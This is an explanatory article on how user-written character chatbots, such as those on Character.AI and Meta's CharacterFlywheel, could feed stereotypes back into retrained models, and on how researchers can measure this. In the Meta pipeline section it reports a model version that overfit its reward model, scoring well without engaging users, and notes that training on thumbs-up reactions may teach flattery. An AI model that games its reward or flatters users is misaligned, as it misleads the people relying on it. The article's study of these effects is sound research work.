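# How user-made AI personas can feed stereotypes back into deployed models, and how to detect it

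## What the feedback loop is and what counts as amplification

A character chatbot is a program that converses in the role of someone, such as a film villain, a school friend or a person its author made up. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. On Character.AI, the best-known such platform, ordinary users write the characters and publish them for others to talk to. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) cites a figure of more than 20 million monthly users for October 2024. A year later, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues had collected 5.76 million characters from about 338,000 creators for *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026).

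Companies that host user-made personas can train later models on the conversations, and they decide which characters new visitors see first. This makes a feedback loop possible. A stereotype that many users write or enjoy could enter the training data, grow stronger in the next model, and influence the conversations that supply the next round of data. Anyone testing for this needs to know how the stereotype could spread and what baseline to compare its strength against.

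### One character's way round the loop

Suppose a user invents a cold billionaire boyfriend. Characters like this are popular. "Billionaire CEO" was the seventh most used character in Lee and Joseph's data, with 215 million chats.

The user begins with a character card, the text that defines the persona (the identity a chatbot plays). Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting, which is the opening message. The greeting usually provides most of the persona's definition because few authors write much else. In Lee and Joseph's sample, 33% of characters had a long description and 4% had a full definition. In our author's greeting, the billionaire looks up from his desk, annoyed, as his new assistant, played by whoever opens the chat, walks in late. The card contains nothing about the assistant's ambitions or the billionaire's past, so the model fills these in from associations it learned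 in training.

Other users now decide whether to chat with the character. In Lee and Joseph's sample, 1.6% of the characters drew over 80% of all interactions, so a few popular characters could supply a large part of a platform's conversations. The platform also logs engagement signals, which are behaviours it treats as approval, such as continuing the chat, giving a thumbs-up or returning the next day. These signals are ambiguous, because a user who keeps typing may enjoy the billionaire's coldness, want to know how the story ends, or be criticising him for it.

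The next step is training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which makes similar replies more probable. The examples can come straight from the logs. Engineers can also use preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same conversation, with one marked as better. For example, the billionaire might smirk and hand over more work in one reply and apologise for his tone in the other. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such pairs to predict which reply people prefer by giving each reply a score. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the probability that reply A beats reply B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

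Engineers use the scores to steer the chatbot. In rejection sampling, they generate several replies, keep the one with the highest score and train on it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot more directly towards replies that score well. Neither method contains an instruction about men, women or money, but if replies with the smirk win most of their pairs, the smirk raises a reply's score and the next model produces it more often. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this general kind at Meta, fed partly by real users' chats and reactions.

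A retraining round is one cycle of deploying a model, collecting data from its use and training its successor. New authors then write characters for the new model after seeing which ones do well on the front page, and some will write another billionaire.

Several kinds of feedback are at work here at once. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five, according to which part of the system a decision changes. They had loans, college admissions, policing and recommendations in mind, so applying the scheme to character chatbots stretches it a little, but all five have a counterpart. Two bear directly on what the model learns:

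- In a *machine-learning model loop*, the system's own decisions determine which data reach the next training set. Users can react only to characters they come across and to replies the model actually produced.
- In a *sampling loop*, the decisions change who stays. People whom domineering boyfriends put off may leave, and the logs then hold the reactions of those who like them.

On the user's side, an *individual loop* changes people's tastes, as when users who see cold billionaire personas for months come to want more of them. A *feature loop* changes only the record of those tastes. Someone who clicks on billionaires because the page offers little else appears to like them. In an *outcome loop*, the system's decision changes the user's reaction before it is recorded, for instance because a prominent place on the page makes a click more likely.

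A feedback loop can perpetuate a bias, strengthen it or weaken it, and we have to measure the effect to know which. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size. A sampling loop shrank one group from 504 users to 89. In a separate run, a feature loop removed an error that had made the system underestimate one group's interest.

### Stereotypes that users ask for and stereotypes that they do not

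A stereotype is an association between a social group and a trait, role or behaviour that people apply to members of the group without regard to the individual. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) describes how people often arrive at a stereotype by attributing one member's behaviour to the whole group. A single reply that portrays a billionaire as cold is therefore not enough to establish a stereotype. The evidence comes from frequencies across many characters, such as whether men tend to get money and command while women get patience, when no author specified either. The simplest check is a counterfactual swap, which involves changing "boyfriend" to "girlfriend", leaving every other word of the character card the same, and comparing the replies.

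Our author asked for coldness, so a model that produces it has followed instructions, and romance readers will recognise the convention. Whether the convention does harm is a separate dispute. Lee and Joseph note that critics accuse the romance genre of reinforcing gender roles, while some feminist scholars think it has the potential to challenge them.

The default persona is how the model behaves when nobody has given it a card or a persona preference (a lasting choice about its tone or what it should remember). If someone asks it for a story about a manager and a secretary and gets a commanding man and a devoted woman, they did not request that pairing and may not notice it.

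Many cases fall in between, because a model adds details to the characters people ask for. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), researchers collected 40 ChatGPT responses for each gender they specified for a character. The male character's goals often concerned career success and leadership, and the text cast him as "the provider". In one response, the female character chose a car to suit "family and adventure needs". When the prompt didn't specify a gender, the responses were noticeably more generic. The test was small, but it separates the gender specified in the prompt from the stereotypes ChatGPT added, such as the male provider.

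Researchers need to keep these cases apart when they measure amplification. If they count every cold billionaire character against the model, they blame it for its users' taste, but they miss what the model adds if they exempt all fiction. The most serious worry about retraining is that an association will spread from fiction whose writers wanted it to a default persona whose users didn't ask for it.

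### Amplification against four baselines

An early measurement of amplification came from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. In the training images that showed cooking, the cook was a man in 33% of cases. In the trained model's predictions for new images, the figure was 16%. Women's share of the cooks thus went from about 67% to 84%. (The paper's abstract gives the same result as "33%" and "68%"; those are the gaps between women's and men's shares, in percentage points.)

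Their bias score for cooking and women is a simple fraction:

b(cooking, woman) = images with a woman cooking ÷ images with a woman or a man cooking

Amplification is the score in the predictions minus the score in the training data. For cooking, an extreme case, it was 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. Across all 212 activities, the mean amplification was 0.050, and fewer than half showed any. The mean was higher, at 0.072, for activities in which one gender already had more than 70% of the training images.

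The model probably relied on the link between activity and gender when the picture gave weak evidence. By analogy, a language model may do the same when a character card gives little detail, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this. They also trained their model only once, on fixed data, so amplification doesn't require a feedback loop. A loop can also run without causing amplification.

Zhao and colleagues compared predictions with training data, but other comparisons are possible. The choice matters because, as Maghool and Ceravolo argue, bias has meaning only relative to some goal or reference. Four baselines are useful here. Suppose researchers ask a new model for 1,000 sketches of a billionaire without mentioning gender, and 80% of the billionaires are men. All the figures in this table are invented.

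| Baseline | Share of men in the baseline | New model minus baseline | Amplification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 85% | −5 points | No |
| Human writing for the same task | 70% | +10 points | Yes |
| Previous model version | 76% | +4 points | Yes |
| Real population of billionaires | 88% | −8 points | No |

The same 80% counts as amplification on two baselines and not on the others. A company could report that its model is less skewed than its data and the world, while a critic reports that it is more skewed than human authors and getting worse, and both would be correct.

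Each comparison has a weakness. Comparing a model's output with its training data is difficult because outsiders rarely see that data. A chatbot also has several training sets, and the share of men may differ between the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples and the preference pairs. Human writing is the fairest comparison for fiction because human authors also follow genre conventions, but someone has to collect it using the same prompts. Real population figures exist for billionaires but not for character types such as the cold boyfriend, and a model that matches a real imbalance may still be undesirable.

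A claim of stereotype amplification is incomplete without a stated baseline. For the feedback loop, the natural baseline is the previous model version. However, companies change many things between versions, so a rise of four points does not by itself show that user data caused it. A drift of one point per round may also look like noise each time, which is a reason to compare against the earliest version as well.

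### Measured links and inferred links

The evidence is best at the start of the loop, where the material is public. Lee and Joseph found that greetings tend to cast the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other figures in the scene. Kieserman and colleagues found that 26% of the most popular Character.AI characters had a card built on a power imbalance, against 16% in a random sample. The imbalance may draw users in, but the correlation could also arise because successful authors happen to favour it or because the platform gave those characters more prominence. The cards also don't show what happens in the chats, and Kieserman and colleagues leave open how far a card determines a chatbot's behaviour.

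Experiments can measure what models add without being asked, as the ChatGPT test illustrates. Meta's use of user data in training is documented, but this doesn't establish that the data contain stereotypes or that any stereotypes survive the filtering.

The remaining steps of the loop rest more on inference. The loop needs engagement signals to favour the stereotyped reply over another reply in the same conversation, and the popularity of whole characters is only indirect evidence of that. Maghool and Ceravolo argue that a model will learn to mimic dominant cultural beliefs if the people who rate its replies systematically favour them, which is reasonable, but they don't measure it. It is also uncertain whether repeated training strengthens a stereotype. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeatedly training a model on its own output mostly leaves its traits unchanged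 or weaker, but warns that repeated updates on user feedback that rewards a trait can easily amplify it. How the new model and the front page affect what people write next is also unclear. Kieserman and colleagues say more work must establish whether chatbots "amplify, normalize, or simply mirror these tendencies" in users who discover such characters on the platform.

No published study has yet measured the whole loop for stereotypes on a live platform. The closest study, *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), concerns politics and examines the links in the loop separately. An earlier experiment with human participants had found that political identity predicts which AI model people choose. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues then trained two copies of each of three models on synthetic feedback, one copy on an audience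 of 90% Democrats and the other on 90% Republicans. Depending on the model, the two copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree.

The effect could also spread beyond the topics of the feedback. When Törnberg and colleagues left a policy area out of the training, one of the three models, Qwen, kept at least about two-thirds of its partisan gap in that area. The other two carried the gap over less consistently. This is some evidence that an association learned in role-play could reach the default persona, but the study tested political opinions, using made-up feedback and a deliberately lopsided audience. The complete cycle of choice, feedback and retraining ran only in a simulation.

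## Find out which persona data reach training

To test a real product for this cycle, a researcher first has to find out what its developer trains on. Users supply four kinds of data: character cards, chats, ratings and persona preferences. A company may keep all four but train on only one. Stereotypes in the other three then can't reach the next model through training, however common they are.

A data-flow map is a simple way to organise the search. It has a column for each kind of data and a row for each of six questions:

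- Does the company store the data? Chats that it deletes before the next training run drop out of the loop.
- What does it filter out? A strict filter for sexual content will remove more romance than homework help.
- How does it choose a sample? A large platform has too many chats to train on them all, so the sampling rule decides how much romance the model sees.
- Who labels the data, and what do they look for?
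- Does the company train on the data, and in what role?
- Does the trained model also supply the default persona?

The question about training needs care because a chat can be used in different ways. Engineers can train on the billionaire's logged smirk. They can also cut the log just before the smirk, generate new replies and train on the best one. With the second method, the scene still comes from users, but the behaviour comes from the model that generates the new replies.

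Each cell should also record how good the evidence is. Engineers who describe their pipeline tell us what the company did, while a privacy policy shows only what the company allows itself to do and may cover data it has never used.

### Meta's pipeline, step by step

The best-documented case is Meta's CharacterFlywheel. Nie and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose language model, and describe 15 versions of a chat model for a product in which users create characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed between August 2024 and spring 2025.

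Some of the conversations come from contractors, user researchers and content specialists, who chat with each new version through an internal interface and comment on it. Millions more come from the public.

Meta can't use all of the public traffic, so it selects a sample in three stages. Filters first remove conversations that fail privacy and safety checks. Software then compares the remaining prompts (each is a conversation up to the point where the model must reply) and discards those very similar to others, which makes the sample more varied than the traffic. If thousands of users begin with the same late arrival at the billionaire's office, this stage should drop many of those prompts.

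Meta applies quotas last. At least 10% of the sample must be first turns, where the model has little to go on except the card and the greeting. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, which stops one billionaire character from dominating the sample but doesn't limit the combined share of many similar ones. Meta also lists region, language, conversation length, the user's purpose, and prompt quality and difficulty as factors it balances or monitors, but not the characters' gender or ethnicity.

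Meta's engineers wanted prompts on which the model did badly. The usual method is to pick the prompts whose replies get the lowest average reward score, but long conversations scored lower whatever their difficulty, and the method over-represented role-play and romance fourfold. Meta instead looked at how much the scores varied between several replies to the same prompt, since a hard prompt tends to produce both good and bad replies. Even a rule that doesn't mention romance can quadruple its share of the training prompts, and an outsider who knew only that Meta "samples difficult prompts" couldn't guess this.

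Trained annotators then judge the replies. They see the character's name, traits and instructions, the conversation so far, and usually two possible replies, which they rank by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. In a separate exercise, they mildly challenge a character and mark replies that don't match its card.

These rankings train the reward models, which supply the main score for later training. The reward models read the character's instructions along with the conversation, so they can learn that a smirk suits a cold billionaire but not a kindly doctor. They could also learn that patience suits a female assistant, but Nie and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

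The annotators often disagreed about what was engaging. In one experiment, three people judged each pair of replies. A reward model that had not been trained on these judgements matched a randomly chosen annotator 59% of the time, and training raised this only to about 60%. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Preferences also carried over poorly from one batch of data to the next. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 did no better than chance on the interactive chats from November, while a model that had seen the November data reached 63%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the live conversations had changed or were harder to judge.

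Users' reactions have a smaller role. Meta tried five engagement signals: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. For each signal, it trained a small model to predict whether a reply would trigger it. Meta kept two signals, continuing the chat and the thumbs-up, and used them only as extra scores when choosing replies for training. Chai, another character platform, has relied on such signals much more heavily.

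Nie and colleagues give several reasons for this caution. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the model is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to get thumbs-ups may learn to flatter. Users also react to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that led to it. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict the reaction by recognising romantic role-play, without judging the reply.

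Training begins with rejection sampling on the latest user traffic. For each prompt, one model from a pool generates replies, and engineers keep the best one only if it scores above a threshold. The pool includes larger models that Meta never deploys to users. The next model therefore trains on prompts from users but mostly imitates replies written by Meta's own models.

Meta mixes these replies with similar ones from its internal chats, safety examples, examples of tool use such as image generation, and corrections for particular failures. It also adds the original fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1, which are anchor data, meaning training data that don't come from the deployed model or its users' reactions. Nie and colleagues don't give the proportions, so we can't tell how much of the mix comes from public chats.

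The next step is a small round of training on preference pairs, mainly for urgent fixes to safety and style, followed by reinforcement learning on recent prompts. Meta compared the newest traffic with prompts from earlier model versions, and the newest traffic did better, raising one measure of engagement by 10.6% and another by 1.6%. A company that cares about engagement therefore has a good reason to train each model on conversations with its immediate predecessor.

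### Version 12 and what Meta monitored

Meta tested each version on randomly chosen users for seven days and compared them with users of the existing model. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among those who did. The change in either is

lift = 100 × (mean with the new model ÷ mean with the old model − 1)

The table shows the lifts next to the reward model's win rate, which is how often the reward model ranked the new model's reply above the old model's.

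| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, public chats | Win rate, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

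Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures. In these figures, which come from their appendix, each measure rose in seven versions, but both rose in only six, and several of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. The lifts also don't show what users liked. Image generation alone raised breadth by 1.7% when Meta introduced it in version 9, about as much as the whole version gained.

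The reward model scored Version 12's replies higher than those of any other version, but user engagement was no broader and was shallower. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted, or learned to score well on the reward model in ways that didn't carry over to people. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for 60%.

They add that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but version 14 exceeded it at 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the failure better. It was 27 points in version 12, compared with 11 in version 14 and 3 in version 11. The evidence for either rule is weak because there was only one clear failure.

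Overfitting exaggerates whatever the reward model scores highly. Meta has seen this with surface features such as emoji, lists and reply length. Its engineers count how often each feature appears in the replies that annotators chose and in those they rejected, and check the model again after every stage of training. They also drop preference pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emoji, to keep the reward model from learning to score replies higher just for their length or emoji.

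Nie and colleagues link version 12's failure to a burst of emoji, which they say later versions corrected. Their appendix doesn't support the claim of a burst. Emoji appeared in 15.9% of version 11's replies and 16.7% of version 12's, both below version 10's 20.2%.

A separate experiment on emoji is more convincing and bears directly on personas. Engineers removed all emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emoji could no longer raise the score. The average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues trace the rise to the prompts, because a chat model strongly imitates the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Meta now cleans the prompts as well as checking the reward model.

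If stereotypes behave like emoji, an even-handed reward model won't be enough to stop the model from learning them. A prompt in which the assistant has already apologised six times would teach the model to write a seventh apology, however the reward model scored it. Nobody has tested this analogy in Meta's pipeline, and it may not hold, because an emoji is a single symbol that is easy to copy, while a stereotype is a pattern across many personas.

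Another of Meta's problems affected people who wrote in Hindi. The model often answered them in English, and the reward model was biased towards English replies in those chats. Meta could fix this bias because it measured it. The company collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and added training examples from failed chats, and failures on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%.

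Meta had no such measure for stereotypes. The production metrics that Nie and colleagues list cover length, formatting, emoji, positive sentiment, stock phrases, preachy tone, needless refusals, cooperation and instruction violations. The nine public benchmarks they used test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Meta could have made every female assistant in the product more submissive without changing any of these scores much.

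The change could even improve one metric, the rate at which the model violates character instructions. That rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, which is good for users who want their characters to stay in role. But the model also plays a stereotyped card more faithfully, as the card's author asked, and this gives the next round of training more stereotyped conversations to draw on.

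The map for Meta's pipeline now looks like this:

| Question | Character cards | Chats | Ratings and reactions | Persona preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Filtered? | Safety checks when a user creates a character | Privacy and safety checks | Yes, but no details | Not mentioned |
| Sampled? | Through their chats, up to 3% each | Near-duplicates removed, then quotas | Not stated | Not mentioned |
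| Labelled? | Annotators mark replies that break with the card | Annotators rank and rewrite replies | They serve as labels | Not mentioned |
| Trained on? | As context for the reward models, and probably for the chat model | Mainly as context for new replies | Two signals help to select replies | Not mentioned |
| Affects the default persona? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |

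The bottom row shows the most important gap. Nie and colleagues optimised a model for characters, but they don't say whether its data or replies also went into training Meta AI, the company's general assistant.

### What other disclosures add

Meta's public documentation doesn't fill that gap. Its training-data page lists "people's interactions with AI at Meta features" among the company's sources and gives continuous improvement as the purpose. "AI at Meta" covers both the general assistant and the company's other AI features, so the wording is consistent with character chats shaping the assistant but doesn't establish that they do. The page doesn't mention user-made characters, sampling rules or reward models, so most of the map depends on the engineers' paper.

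There is no such paper for Character.AI. The company acknowledges in its training-data documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data it processes and filters may contain personal information, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Its August 2025 privacy policy allows it to train on chat messages and voice recordings, and characters that a user has made public may stay on the platform after that user deletes the account, according to the automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Privacy Policy*. Under the terms of service, users also give the company a permanent licence to their characters and chats, according to ConductAtlas' *Perpetual Irrevocable Content License*.

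We therefore know that Character.AI trains on chats and has permission to use the cards. The disclosures don't show whether it trains on the cards separately or only as part of the chats, or what share of the traffic it samples.

According to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, users in the European Economic Area and the UK can stop Character.AI from training generative models on their new chats. Users who opt out still choose characters and help make them popular, but their new chats don't enter the training data. If they differ from other users in what they enjoy, the model will learn from a skewed group. An auditor should therefore ask how many people opted out and where they live.

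Developers of general assistants also train on chats. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a study of six leading US companies, all of which feed user inputs back into their models.

 

In 2025, Anthropic also adopted an opt-out model for training on chats. It had previously trained on them only if users turned the setting on (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

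Since September of that year, Anthropic has trained on chats unless users switch the setting off. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists chats and coding sessions as sources of training data when users allow their use.

Business customers are often an exception. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company doesn't train by default on data from its business products or its API, which lets other companies build on its models. If a start-up runs its characters on OpenAI's models through the API, its users' chats stay out of OpenAI's training unless the start-up opts in. The start-up may still use those chats to choose which characters to promote, so an auditor has to trace how chats are used at both companies.

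People also create personas in general assistants, for instance by asking ChatGPT to play a jealous boyfriend. If the developer trains on these chats, role-play and ordinary requests can both end up in the same model's training data. This is probably the most direct way for a user-made persona to influence a model's default persona, but the disclosures don't show how much role-play remains after filtering.

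### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts and sell assets under court supervision. The assets on offer included the models, the training datasets and users' private conversations.

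A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction off Character.AI users' private chats. The proposed sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Each chat came with a link to the user's profile and metadata. The coalition complained that nothing in the deal limited what the buyer could do with the data.

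Jones, citing the states' filings, reports that Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records, at least in material respects, of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. Jones wants a thorough review of these records. They could help map the data flow by showing whether chats from a certain period or region went into a certain model. A researcher would need to know this to connect a change in the model with a change in its data. The records might not include the sampling rules or the annotators' instructions.

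The states also asked the court to exclude some sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy children's data and any models built on them. Jones argues that deleting chats doesn't erase what a company has built with them. Likewise, a stereotype that a model has learned from chats stays in the model after the chats are deleted.

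Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won Character.ai's platform, brand, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the buyer was formed on 13 November and that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors backs it. Disney is to pay $20 million for certain claims and a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

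The buyer will receive adults' accounts, characters and chat histories so that people can go on using them, but not the accounts or associated data of users under 18. The announcement doesn't exclude from the sale any models that the company may already have trained on minors' chats. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

If the sale goes through, the buyer will hold cards, chats and models from the same platform. With the provenance records, it could study the feedback loop in a way that no outsider can. It could also train new models on the archive, perhaps under a different policy, so a pre-sale account of which Character.AI data reach training may soon be out of date.

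### What an outsider can lawfully learn

Section 3111 of California's Civil Code requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement has applied since January 2026 and covers systems available to the public in California, including character platforms and general assistants. For example, QuillBot's disclosure under the law, *AI Models and Training Data*, addresses the kinds and amount of data, their purpose, how the company acquired them, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material.

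Companies may answer only in very general terms. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its sources. That phrase covers both a user's role-play and a paid expert's corrections. Such a summary can confirm that user data reach training, but it won't give the cap per character, the share of romance or the annotators' criteria, so the rows on sampling and labelling stay empty.

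The European Union's Digital Services Act covers fewer companies, but Article 40 lets researchers apply to a national regulator for data that a platform doesn't publish. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so a study of stereotypes could qualify. The company can ask for changes to the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

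However, the article applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users worldwide in late 2024, well below that threshold. Instagram is designated, but it is less clear whether the article covers its character chats. The Act defines an online platform as a service that disseminates content to the public, which fits a published character much better than a private conversation with one. Researchers who want Meta's chat samples or preference pairs would probably have to argue that these data help explain a risk on Instagram itself.

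Individual users have a narrower right under European data protection law to ask a company for a copy of their personal data, including their own chats. If volunteers pooled these copies, researchers could see what people wrote and how the characters replied. But the copies wouldn't show which conversations the company had used for training.

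## Measure the stereotypes in the characters that users write and use

Outsiders can't see most of a platform's training pipeline, but they can read its public characters, and researchers have collected millions of them. The character cards show which stereotypes users write into their characters, and the chat counts show which characters users chat with most. Neither shows what a model learns, because the platform may never train on a given card, and a model may play the character in a way its author didn't intend.

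### Choosing the cards and coding them

Researchers who study cards need a list to sample from, and Character.AI doesn't publish a complete one. Lee and Joseph built theirs by following links between users. Their crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, ran from July 2024 to January 2025. It started with the creators whose characters appeared on the front page, moved on to everyone those creators followed, and continued until it had visited more than two-thirds of the accounts it had found. It copied up to five randomly chosen characters per user and collected about 3 million characters from 1.27 million users.

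Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million Character.AI characters. They first found 784,000 through the site map (a list of the site's pages), which the company has since withdrawn, and then found most of the rest through the creators' pages.

Each way of collecting characters skews the sample. A crawl that starts on the front page favours popular and well-connected creators, but the cap of five characters per creator underrepresents prolific ones. The ten most-followed creators in Lee and Joseph's data had made between 100 and 700 characters each, so the crawler skipped nearly all of their work. The site map lacked some popular characters, including impersonations of real people such as Elon Musk. Neither team could see private characters.

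The next step is coding, which means recording what each card contains according to written definitions. Kieserman and colleagues define a power imbalance as unequal financial, social or physical power between the character and the user. A card that makes the user a personal maid would count, and so would a card in which the character has burned down the user's village.

Two people should code some of the same cards, to test whether the definitions are clear. Their raw agreement can look better than it is. If each coder finds a power imbalance in 16% of cards, they will agree on about 73% of the cards by luck, mostly because both say "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

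κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Coders who agree on 90% of these cards get a kappa of only 0.63. Kieserman and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.82 across their codes. But they found power imbalance harder to agree on than unhealthy attachment, because words such as "jealous" and "possessive" often indicate unhealthy attachment.

To find a stereotype, researchers also have to record each character's gender and power together. Kieserman and colleagues used a language model to extract the characters' gender, and it matched human coders on 93% of the cards that indicated a gender. Among popular cards that indicated one, 87% included at least one man and 17% at least one woman. But the team reports gender and power separately. When most characters are men, most powerful characters will be men too, even if users give power to female characters at the same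 rate. A difference in rates would be evidence of a stereotype, for example if 30% of male characters but only 15% of female characters had power over the user. Researchers could calculate these rates from the data set, but the published figures don't include them.

### How greetings describe "you"

Lee and Joseph looked at a smaller unit, the phrase that follows a form of the verb "to be". They kept 2,135,118 English greetings longer than 50 letters. From "you were a doctor", their software extracted "you" and "a doctor". It did the same for "he", "she", "they" and named characters. This produced one set of phrases describing the user and another describing everyone else in the scene.

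Simple counts are a poor way to compare two such sets of text. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows why, using US Senate speeches on abortion. When words were ranked by the raw difference in use between the parties, "the" and "of" looked Republican, because the ranking favours whichever party speaks more. Comparing proportions removed that error and revealed substantive differences, such as Republicans' emphasis on babies and Democrats' on women. But "to" still dominated the Democratic list, because the proportions of very common words vary most by chance, so these words crowd out more informative ones.

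Monroe and colleagues' solution includes a score called weighted log-odds. Suppose a phrase occurs *a* times among the *A* phrases that describe other characters, and *b* times among the *B* phrases that describe "you". The score is z:

δ = log[(a + α) ÷ (A + α₀ − a − α)] − log[(b + α) ÷ (B + α₀ − b − α)]

z = δ ÷ √[1 ÷ (a + α) + 1 ÷ (b + α)]

Each logarithm measures the odds of finding the phrase in one pile, so δ is positive if the phrase is more typical of the other characters and negative if it is more typical of the user. The α is a number of imaginary extra occurrences of the phrase, and α₀ is their total over all phrases. Adding them to both piles pulls the score of a rare phrase towards zero. The software that Lee and Joseph used estimates these extra counts from the data by default, according to its guide, *Tidy Log Odds* (Silge and Schnoebelen, 2022). Dividing by the square root,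 which is the standard error, gives more weight to differences that are based on many observations.

As an invented example, suppose each pile contains 10,000 phrases. "Cold" describes other characters 30 times and the user 10 times, while "a beekeeper" describes other characters 3 times and the user once. Both phrases are three times as common for other characters, but "cold" has a z of about 3.0 and "a beekeeper" about 1.0, leaving out α for simplicity. The difference for "cold" is probably real, whereas one more greeting about beekeeping could change the result for "a beekeeper" considerably.

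In Lee and Joseph's data, the phrases most typical of the other characters included "rude", "cold" and descriptions of them as bullies. The user was more often "a new student", "alone" or a friend. Phrases for the other characters frequently gave a gender, usually male, while those for the user rarely did, apart from "pregnant".

These scores rank phrases by the strength of the evidence, so they don't measure how many greetings put the user in a weak position. With two million greetings, even a small difference in how often a common phrase appears can produce a high z.

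Lee and Joseph next scored the phrases for power and gender. They relied on word embeddings, which represent each phrase as a list of numbers so that phrases with similar uses have similar numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "weak" from those for "strong" gives a direction, and a phrase's position along that direction is its power score. In the simplest version of the method,

power score = v · d ÷ |d|, where d = vector("strong") − vector("weak")

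and v is the vector for the phrase. A line between "man" and "woman" gives a gender score in the same way. The 100 phrases most typical of the user were, on average, less powerful and more feminine than the 100 most typical of the other characters (p < 0.0001). The result held when Lee and Joseph used the top 200, 300, 400 or 500 phrases.

Embeddings reflect the stereotypes in the text they were learned from. They may place "a nurse" nearer to "woman" than to "man", whichever gender the author had in mind. They are therefore useful for measuring a phrase's cultural associations but unreliable for determining whether the user in a given greeting is a woman.

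As a check, two graduate students who didn't know the purpose of the task each judged 300 randomly chosen greetings. They compared the user with the character and with anyone else in the scene.

| How the greeting portrays the user | Share of judgements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Less powerful | 42.8% | 38.6% to 47.2% |
| More powerful | 16.8% | 12.6% to 21.2% |
| Equally powerful, or unclear | 40.4% | Not reported |
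| More feminine | 33.3% | 29.3% to 37.6% |
| Less feminine | 9.7% | 5.7% to 13.9% |
| Equally feminine, or unclear | 57.0% | Not reported |

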